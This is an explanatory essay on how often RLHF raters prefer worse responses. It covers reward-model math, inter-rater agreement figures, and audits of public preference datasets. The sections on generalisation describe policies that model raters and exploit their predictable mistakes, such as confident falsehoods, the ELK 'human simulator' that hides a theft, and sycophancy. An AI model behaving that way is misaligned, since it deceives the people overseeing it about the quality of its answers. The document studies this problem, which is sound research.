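# How often human raters prefer the worse response in RLHF data, and whether it is rare enough to matter

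## How preference labels train a model, and what it means for a rater to be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. For a language model, a person usually reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use the method when nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as a helpful explanation or a tactful refusal. Its weakness is that raters sometimes choose badly, because they overlook mistakes and enjoy hearing that they are right, and the model learns from those choices too. How often raters choose badly, and whether a model could predict when they will, therefore affects what the training teaches.

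### From a choice to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. It trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a direct predecessor of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's training recipe is still the standard way to explain RLHF.

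OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two responses to one prompt with a label for the one the rater chose. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. "Rater" here means whoever supplies the label, whether a contractor, an expert, an ordinary user or sometimes another AI. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that raters would choose. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model itself, called the policy, to produce responses with high reward.

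No human takes part in that last step. The policy receives scores from the reward model, so a habit of the raters reaches it only if the reward model has picked the habit up, and the reward model can add mistakes of its own. Partly for that reason Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the earlier model, trained only to imitate the contractors' examples. The policy's reward is reduced when a response becomes much more probable than it was under $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much.

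To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The training penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all pairs. If 100 raters saw this pair and 73 chose A, a difference of almost exactly 1 would minimize the total penalty for their choices, because $\ln(73/27) \approx 0.99$.

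The reward model therefore estimates how raters will choose, and it reflects quality only to the extent that raters choose by it. Rater mistakes on a given pair shrink the fitted difference in reward between the two responses, and reverse its sign if a majority of raters are wrong. Suppose A is the better response. If 80 of 100 raters choose it, the difference is $\ln(80/20)$, about 1.39 in A's favour. If 60 do, it falls to 0.41, which still favours A. If only 40 do, it becomes −0.41, and the policy gets more reward for the worse response.

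The labels also carry limited information. Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some early projects asked raters how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a plain A-or-B label before training. Outsiders can check little of this in current systems. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

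### Two things the same labels could teach

A policy could earn high reward in two ways. It may have learned a goodness heuristic, a tendency to produce responses that are actually good, regardless of who will judge them. Or it may do rater-modelling, which means predicting what the rater will approve, mistakes included, and producing that.

A policy with the goodness heuristic and a rater-modelling policy both answer 102 when asked for 17 times 6, since any rater with a calculator will approve the right answer. They can differ when asked why an aeroplane's wing produces lift. A popular explanation says that air passing over the curved top has further to go and must speed up to rejoin the air below. This is false, because the upper stream reaches the trailing edge before the lower one. But many people learned the explanation at school, and a rater who did may prefer it to an accurate account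 of how the wing turns the air downward. With such a rater, the policy with the goodness heuristic gives the accurate account and loses the comparison, while the rater-modelling policy gives the popular explanation and wins. If the rater is an aerodynamicist, both policies give the accurate account. The two policies differ only on prompts where raters approve of a worse answer, so labels from all the other prompts carry no information about which policy the training has produced.

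Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments, drew this contrast in a 2015 essay, "Two Kinds of Generalization", about systems that label videos. One system predicts the label a person would assign, while the other connects descriptions with videos directly, roughly as a person's brain does. The two give the same labels on ordinary footage, but if a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, the first system may well answer "apple". Christiano thought a search for the simplest program would tend to find the first system, and a search for small circuits would tend to find the second.

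Six years later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, returned to the idea. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and has a component, the "reporter", that answers questions about what is going on. The reporter could be a "direct translator", which puts the AI's own understanding into human terms, or a "human simulator", which answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still seems to be there, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well.

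The two score equally when the training answers are flawless, and *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account of the report for general readers, compares the result to a coin flip. When the answers are flawed, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the flaws. Christiano made the same point in a 2021 post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, using the names "intended policy" and "instrumental policy". The post specifies that *predictable* errors in the data give the instrumental policy its advantage.

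The diamond story closely resembles RLHF, but its reporter must state what another part of the system has worked out. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors in data, and worried more that the human simulator might be easier to learn. The labels matter more for a chatbot that already gives mostly good answers.

### Wrong by what standard?

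The divergence rate is the share of preference pairs in which the rater chose the worse response. Nobody can compute it from the labels alone, because they record only which response the rater chose. Disagreement between raters is only indirect evidence of error. Measuring the rate requires a separate standard for which response is better, and every available standard has a defect.

The clearest standard for judging a rater wrong is an answer that a machine can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests. Lambert gives the example of a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Developers can use such checks to build preference pairs without raters, or to grade raters. But a poem can follow the rule and still be dreadful. The checks also cannot rank two correct answers or two incorrect ones, and most chatbot requests cannot be checked this way.

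In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran experiments in simulations, where the true reward is available, so they could compare human labels with labels from a synthetic rater that always followed the game's actual score. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, whether or not it had yet earned points. The agent they trained outscored one trained on the real score, which shows that labels that depart from the reference judgement can still train a better agent.

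*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) generalizes that observation. Its example is a choice between a quick route beside a cliff and a slower, safer one. The quick route is better for a driver who can stay on the road, but if the trained policy would drive off the cliff, the rater should have picked the slower one. The correct label therefore depends on what the trained policy will be able to do, which a rater can only guess. With language models, raters usually judge the two responses as written.

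Expert judgements make it possible to check raters on questions in medicine or law, but each label costs enough to keep samples small. Experts also disagree with each other, and may grade a response for its rigour when the person who asked wanted something they could use quickly. A cheaper alternative is to give the original rater more help. The essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people may answer "A or B?" less accurately than "A or B, in light of this argument?". The rater's considered judgement then becomes the standard for checking their hasty one. However, someone has to choose the argument, and a bad but persuasive one makes the standard worse.

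We can also judge a response by what happens later, such as whether the code still runs after a month or the advice worked. These outcomes come closest to what users care about, but they arrive too late for most training runs and depend partly on luck. The user's own view would help, but paid raters usually don't have it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and could misread what the user intended.

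In the same project, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed the first instructions could have produced labels that count as errors under the second. A divergence rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the judgement the labels were compared against.

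### Slips, habits and tastes

A random error is a wrong label that follows no learnable pattern, as when a tired rater means to click the left-hand response and clicks the right. Contractors for the 2017 system spent three to five seconds on an average comparison. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was chosen at random, reasoning that people make occasional errors however obvious the choice is. Half of those random answers would be right, so the assumption implies 5% wrong labels even on the clearest pairs. A policy cannot learn to exploit these errors, because nothing in the prompt or the responses predicts where they will occur.

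A systematic error follows a pattern. If a rater tends to choose the longer of two responses, even when the extra paragraph contains a false claim, a policy can learn to add the paragraph. Lambert mentions several such habits, including giving too much weight to a response's opening words and favoring certain formatting. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users who need correcting.

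Some disputed labels are not errors. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Two careful readers can disagree, and no expert or later outcome will show that either was mistaken. Pairs like this should not count toward the divergence rate.

Differences in taste still affect what a model learns. If raters as a group reliably prefer one style of verse, a policy that predicts this preference earns reward for it, even though no rater has made an error. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues observe that any arbitrariness in human answers helps the human simulator in this way, and they propose penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. Whether a preference is a taste or an error can also depend on the task.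 A fondness for confident phrasing is harmless in a poem, but it is a systematic error in an answer about drug doses where the confidence hides real doubt.

### Four different rates

"How often raters are wrong" can mean any of four quantities, and these can differ widely. Suppose raters label 1,000 preference pairs. On 900 of them, raters make random slips and choose the worse response 15% of the time. On the other 100, the worse response is longer and sounds more confident, and raters choose it 80% of the time. The first group yields 135 wrong labels and the second yields 80, so the raw divergence rate is 215 out of 1,000, or 21.5%.

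That figure gives a near-tie the same weight as a dangerous falsehood. Suppose choosing the worse response loses one point of quality on a ten-point scale in the first group of pairs and four points in the second. The average loss is then 0.455 points per pair, and the 80 assured responses account for 37% of the errors but 70% of the loss. Another rater habit, such as a fondness for bullet points, might instead produce hundreds of wrong labels but almost no loss of quality.

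Predictable divergence, the part that a model could foresee from the prompt and the responses, is much smaller than the raw rate here. Even a perfect forecaster of these raters would predict the better response in each of the 900 ordinary pairs, because raters choose it 85% of the time. It would predict the worse response only in the other 100 pairs, and it would be right in 80 of them, so predictable divergence is 8%. The fitted reward has the wrong sign only on those 100 pairs, so they are where modelling the raters helps.

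All these figures describe the responses in the dataset, but training changes the responses a policy produces. Suppose training rewards length and assurance, and pairs with a long, assured, worse response grow to 300 in every 1,000. The raters' habits haven't changed, but the raw rate is now 34.5% and the predictable part is 24%. The relevant rate for a trained policy is therefore the one measured on its own responses. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from models that had not yet trained against a reward model. An error rate measured on those labels would be a poor estimate of the rate for the finished system. Lambert describes collecting labels on a model's own recent outputs as important. Doing so narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, because the policy keeps changing after each batch.

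Christiano's impression in the 2021 post is that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable models to generalise in the intended way. One argument for that hope depends on how often raters prefer the worse response. The argument is that raters approve the better response on nearly all training tasks, so a model that has already learned to produce good responses collects almost all the available reward. Modelling the raters would earn it only a tiny amount of extra reward on average, which is called the reward gap. Training therefore has little tendency to replace the goodness heuristic with predictions about raters.

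## What agreement between raters reveals about error

Few developers have measured how often raters prefer the better response, because most preference pairs have a single label and no reference judgement. Developers usually publish inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two raters give the same label to the same pair. For choices between two responses, agreement has mostly been between 60% and 80%, compared with 50% if both raters chose at random. The rate of disagreement is not the rate of error, because two raters can make the same mistake or disagree when neither is wrong.

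### The published figures

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked hired raters to choose the most cheerful of four continuations of a book excerpt, or the best of four summaries of a Reddit post (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). When two of the researchers answered the same questions, they picked the same option about 60% of the time, against 25% for random picks. The main text gives the agreement between researchers and hired raters as 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries. The appendix instead gives those figures for pairs of hired raters, and lists agreement between researchers and hired raters as 44% and 38%. By either account, the researchers agreed with each other much more than anyone agreed with the hired raters.

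Researchers have more ways to disagree when choosing among four options than between two, so these agreement rates look worse than they are. If each researcher's mistakes were spread evenly across the three worse options, 60% agreement would mean that each picked the best option about 76% of the time.

For its next summarization project, OpenAI switched to comparing summaries in pairs and supervised its raters closely. It trained them on shared examples, kept those who agreed with its researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 73% agreement between researchers, plus or minus four points, and 77% between researchers and hired raters, plus or minus two. The margins overlap, and OpenAI had selected the hired raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the higher figure doesn't show that the hired raters were the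 better judges.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled the training data, all of whom had passed a screening test. A second group, who were not screened and labelled none of the training data, agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%.

Anthropic got a lower figure when it compared its researchers' choices with its crowdworkers'. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues report that the two groups agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. Anthropic had chosen the crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them by agreement. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With so few pairs,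 chance alone could also move the figure by about five points either way.

Newer projects report similar numbers. *TaP* (2025) describes a system that generates preference data automatically. Its human raters, who could also declare a tie, agreed on almost 80% of 300 samples. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement on specialist work can be higher when raters follow detailed criteria, as in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where it was roughly 80%.

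Some datasets appear to do far better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs that NVIDIA collected. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A$ is the observed agreement. If raters choose each of two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. NVIDIA used a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement more heavily when two raters strongly prefer opposite responses than when their ratings differ slightly.

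The 0.890 describes the data after heavy filtering. Three to five people rated each pair, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most, then discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. This procedure would raise agreement even among people who were guessing. If five raters chose between two options by coin toss, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would always produce perfect agreement. NVIDIA's six-step scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the same kind of filtering gave a kappa of 0.843, and dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878.

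Agreement is lower in unfiltered data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair. Raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. Filtering may well produce better training data, but agreement measured after filtering is weak evidence of how often an ordinary rater errs.

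### From agreement to an error rate

Turning agreement into an error rate takes some assumptions. Suppose that one response in every pair is better, that each rater picks it with probability $p$ on every pair, and that one rater's mistakes have no connection with the other's. The two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and solving for the error rate gives

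$$1 - p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If contractors err independently and at the same rate, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate implies that each was wrong about 16.4% of the time. Two contractors would both be right on 69.9% of response pairs, both be wrong on 2.7%, and disagree on the remaining 27.4%.

Under these assumptions, agreement is always lower than accuracy because a mistake by either rater can make them disagree. Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. By the formula, those experts were each right about 83% of the time. A model that always identified the better report would match a single expert on 83% of pairs and the majority of three experts on about 92%.

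The equation also has a second solution, an error rate of 83.6%, because contractors who were wrong that often would agree with each other exactly as often as contractors who were wrong 16.4% of the time. We reject it because we believe raters usually do better than chance, but the agreement figure is not evidence for that. A more realistic version of the problem arises when raters do well overall but badly on certain kinds of pair.

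Suppose that in 10 of every 100 pairs, the worse response contains a fluent, confident falsehood that fools every rater. Since the raters agree on all 10, an overall agreement of 72.6% means they agree on 62.6 of the other 90, or 69.6%. The formula gives an error rate of 18.7% on those 90 pairs. Adding the 10 shared mistakes gives 26.9 wrong labels per 100. The published agreement figure is therefore consistent with an error rate of either 16% or 27%, and in the second case more than a third of the errors come from a pattern that a policy could learn.

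The table applies both calculations to the published figures for choices between two responses.

| Who labelled the same pairs | Agreement | Error rate, independent mistakes | Error rate, with shared mistakes on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors, training group | 72.6% | 16.4% | 26.9% |
| InstructGPT contractors, second group | 77.3% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| OpenAI researchers, summaries | 73% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
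| Experts, research reports | 71.4% | 17.3% | 27.8% |
| Anthropic researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 24.5% | 36.0% |

The last row also assumes that the researchers and the crowdworkers were equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, every disagreement would be a crowdworker's mistake, and the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% even without shared mistakes. If the researchers were wrong 10% of the time, it would be about 34%. Comparing crowdworkers with researchers is therefore more informative than comparing them with each other, but only to the extent that the researchers are more accurate.

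Mistakes can distort the estimate even when only most raters share them. In the invented dataset of the previous section, raters chose the worse response on 15% of the 900 ordinary pairs and 80% of the 100 deceptive ones. Two such raters would agree on 74.5% of the ordinary pairs and 68% of the deceptive ones, or 73.9% overall. From that agreement, the formula would estimate an error rate of 15.5%, when the real rate is 21.5%. Agreement is only a little lower on the deceptive pairs, so a developer looking for problems would have little reason to inspect them.

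Adding raters helps with random errors. In the summarization project, individual raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time on the pairs that had enough labels, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. If all mistakes were independent and researchers were as error-prone as raters, the majority should have agreed with researchers 78.2% of the time. If everyone, including researchers, also made the same mistakes on a tenth of the pairs, that figure should have been 77.3%. The observed 77% fits both cases about equally well, although they imply quite different error rates.

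More raters also cost more. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares ratings of text and audio, finds that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per item. For text, even about nine raters fell slightly short of the level usually considered good. Reliability here means that another panel of the same size would give similar average ratings. If both panels missed the same flaw in a response, their ratings would be wrong in the same way, and that agreement would raise the reliability score.

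Anthropic's data contain a likely example of raters sharing an error. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking from them. They report that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If two crowdworkers don't open the link, they will probably agree that the response with a source looks better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters of their summaries took a similar shortcut, checking accuracy by looking for copied sentences. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences.

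The same Anthropic sample also gives some evidence of random error. The largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One plausible reason is that the model could not learn the crowdworkers' random errors and reproduced mainly their consistent preferences. Their preference for responses with broken links was consistent, so a reward model could learn it.

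High agreement between AI judges needs the same caution. In *TaP*, different language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, well above the human figure. The models may be more accurate than people, but they may also share tendencies because developers train them on similar text. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the agreement figure alone.

When two raters make the same mistake, some feature of the responses has usually misled them both, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. Shared errors are therefore largely predictable, and a policy that models its raters would exploit them. An agreement study counts every shared error as a success because the two raters agree.

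### Near-ties, forced choices and taste

The formula can also overestimate error, because it assumes that every pair has a better response. Suppose instead that raters never miss a clear difference and choose at random when two responses are about equally good. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate would then mean that 54.8% of the pairs were near-ties and that no rater had preferred a clearly worse response.

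Near-ties explain part of the disagreement between raters. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest summary comparisons, which paired a model's summary with a person's, but on only about 65% of the hardest, where both summaries came from the same trained policy. RLHF datasets contain many pairs like the hardest ones, since developers often sample both responses from one model. Lv and colleagues made their comparisons hard on purpose by removing weak reports before the experts saw them. Agreement among the OpenAI researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed a comparison. Discussion can reveal a mistake that one person missed, but it can also lead one person to defer to the other.

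Many labelling forms don't allow ties. NVIDIA's scale for HelpSteer3 ranges from "slightly better" to "much better" for each response, so a rater with no preference has to report a slight one. When people can choose a tie, some do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and 18% of their usable answers were "about the same", even though the researchers had selected those pairs for having substantial differences.

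How a study counts ties can change its agreement rate considerably. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank research reports from several AI systems and found 55.0% agreement, counting it as a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They write that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for such cases. That cannot be right as stated, because half credit on all of the remaining 45% would bring the total only to 77.5%. They also found substantially higher agreement when they compared three systems of clearly different quality, a result that doesn't depend on this calculation.

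OpenAI's summarization figures leave out pairs where either person expressed indifference, and Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences from its dataset. Including forced choices between nearly equal responses would have lowered both projects' agreement figures. It is therefore unsafe to rank projects by these figures, even when all of them had raters compare pairs of responses.

People also agree more when their preferences are strong. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports that designs participants strongly preferred were also the majority's choice 77.7% of the time, against 66.9% for weak preferences. Wrong labels on weak preferences usually reduce quality only slightly, because the two responses are close in quality. Low-confidence labels can still help in training, since leaving them out made the reward model less accurate in the summarization project.

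Raters also disagree because they value different things. In one project that trained a small chatbot to be both helpful and safe, crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave a single overall preference, 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness, and 66.53% when they judged only safety. Agreement was probably lower on the overall question because raters had to weigh helpfulness against safety, and they weighed them differently. Applying the formula would count this difference as error, giving an error rate of 26% for the overall question and 19% for helpfulness. Clearer questions may also have prevented some real mistakes. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of them under the separate questions, but fewer than 80% under the single one.

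Hwang and colleagues found such differences between individual experts. One expert's overall rankings most closely followed that person's own scores for relevance and coverage, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. Agreement also varied by subject. The experts in Lv and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, but only 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. Differences in priorities probably explain more of this disagreement than carelessness does, since the same pool of people is unlikely to be so much more careless about art.

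### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters sometimes contradict their own earlier choices, which differences of taste between people cannot explain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when their first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better".

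If participants had fixed preferences and each answer had the same independent chance of being a mistake, 68% consistency would imply mistakes in 20% of answers. That is higher than the error rate implied for InstructGPT's contractors, even though these participants were judging responses to their own questions and didn't have to guess what someone else wanted. However, the test was small, and changing an answer to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Some participants may also have wanted something different three days later.

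*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same instability in two larger datasets. Annotators rated AI responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales that run to 100. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find similar items rated by the same person. They called two ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of an annotator's usual shifts.

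In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 such pairs were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, so annotators with many similar pairs must have been much more consistent than the rest. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 pairs were inconsistent, and the median annotator's rate was 36.7%. One PRISM annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

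The PluriHarms rate needs a correction because a careful annotator could look inconsistent. All 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those, the prompts differed enough in meaning that one deserved a higher harm score. For the three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 29.2% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

These are scores for single items, and a rater whose scores vary may still choose consistently between two responses. A person who is stricter on Tuesday than on Monday may score both responses 20 points lower and still prefer the same one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings differ significantly, so a rate measured on one cannot be assumed to apply to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences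 to be stable where one response is clearly better, and worry more about questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a politician.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random slips in both directions would mostly cancel out in a large panel, but the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency pushes the combined verdict towards leniency. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to differ by 15 points and will look consistent regardless of why they score so high. The study had no independent verdict on which prompts were harmful,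 so the 18.6% is not an error rate, and it is unknown whether the stricter panel was more accurate.

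## Audits of preference datasets: mislabelled pairs and rewards for style

Agreement figures don't reveal the mistakes that raters share, so researchers have to audit the dataset itself to find them. In some audits, they judge the pairs again and count the labels that look wrong. In others, they look for features, such as length or a confident tone, that predict which response raters chose. A policy could exploit such a feature, but showing that it leads raters to prefer worse responses requires further evidence.

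### Re-judging Anthropic's data

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited the pairs of responses that Anthropic's crowdworkers had labelled for its helpful and harmless assistant. They scored both responses in every pair with each of eight reward models that had high scores on RewardBench, a standard test of such models. A reward model agreed with the crowdworker if it scored the crowdworker's chosen response higher.

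| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The first two rows add up to just over 25% of the dataset, which Yeh and colleagues describe as a sign of serious unreliability. This share is not an error rate, because the reward models make mistakes too. In the second row they disagree with one another, so at least one must be wrong about each pair. The eight models also do poorly on difficult cases, scoring between 50.7% and 76.8% on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

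Yeh and colleagues therefore had three annotators judge 160 pairs. They drew 40 at random from each of four groups, which differed in how many reward models had agreed with the original label. Half of each 40 were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators could say that the chosen response was better, that the rejected one was better, that both were good or that both were bad, and they explained their answers. They agreed with the original label more often when more reward models had agreed with it.

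In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The crowdworker preferred a response that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that recommended a large dog bed, a pillow and toys. No reward model ranked the two responses the same way, and few people would defend the label. The crowdworker may have enjoyed the joke or clicked the wrong button.

To find out why labels went wrong, Yeh and colleagues looked at the pairs in the "none" sample where most of the annotators also opposed the original label. They attributed 64% of these pairs to plain mislabelling and the rest to differences over criteria, subjective questions, or two bad responses. Their percentages for each cause fit a total of 33 pairs, 21 of them plainly mislabelled, and no other total up to 40.

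The 64% is a share of about 33 pairs, so it cannot be multiplied by the 25%. Multiplying it by 7.11% would also be slightly wrong, because the 64% leaves out the sampled pairs where the annotators did not oppose the crowdworker. Yeh and colleagues misread the figure when they later write that 64% of human mistakes occur in the "none" group, a share they did not measure. It is better to multiply 52.5% (21 of the 40 sampled pairs) by 7.11%, the share of the dataset that the sample represents. This gives 3.7% of all labels, but the sample is so small that sampling error alone could mean the true figure is anywhere from about 2.6% to 4.8%.

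The 3.7% is far below the error rates of 24% to 37% implied by Anthropic's own comparison of researchers with crowdworkers. The two results are compatible because the 3.7% covers only mistakes so clear that eight reward models and a majority of annotators all disagreed with the label. It leaves out every mistake in the other three rows, which hold 93% of the data, and close calls, which probably account for much of the disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, also suspected that this dataset has noisier labels than others, because reward models trained on it lost confidence sooner when labels were deliberately flipped.

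### Judges trained on the labels they judge

Using reward models to check human labels is circular, since reward models learn from human labels. Yeh and colleagues report that at least five of their eight reward models had been trained on the Anthropic dataset, the same one they were used to check, along with other datasets.

This circularity can bias the audit in either direction. A reward model that had learned the crowdworkers' preference for responses with broken web links would agree with the labels that reflect it, and the audit would count those labels as sound, so it is especially likely to miss systematic errors. Reward models also have their own biases, some of them shared because their training data overlap. Agreement among eight models is therefore weaker evidence against a crowdworker's label than eight independent judgments would be, and some of the labels they reject will be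 correct.

The human re-judging corrects for the second problem. In about 7 of the 40 sampled pairs where every reward model disagreed with the crowdworker, the annotators did not. Re-judging does much less to catch errors that people and reward models share. The annotators also judged 40 pairs from the "all 8" group, but an annotator who doesn't open a link will make the same mistake as the crowdworker. Forty pairs is also a small sample. If one label in 20 in that group were wrong, a sample of 40 would contain no wrong labels about 13% of the time.

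Unlike the reward models, the annotators could reject both responses. They often did so on harmlessness pairs, where, for example, both responses might help someone cheat in an exam. The original crowdworker had to pick one anyway, and Yeh and colleagues think such choices were close to random. This helps to explain why the reward models disagreed much more about harmlessness.

Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset by flipping the labels that contradicted all eight reward models and removing pairs from the groups where both responses were often bad. They trained a model on the result, and GPT-4o judged its responses at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. This is encouraging, but the judge was another AI. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, so cleaning could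 raise a model's scores by shifting the data toward the style these judges prefer. Accuracy at predicting labels also rose, from 72% on the original test set to 83% on the cleaned one. Some of that gain is probably automatic, because labels cleaned using reward models are easier for a model to predict.

### Second opinions on public votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, which developers also use as training data. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors know what their prompts were for, but nobody pays them to read carefully or check facts.

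The site's founders had two experts re-judge a sample of 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Visitors agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of contests and 90% in the other. The paper attributes most of the gap between visitor-expert and expert-expert agreement to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

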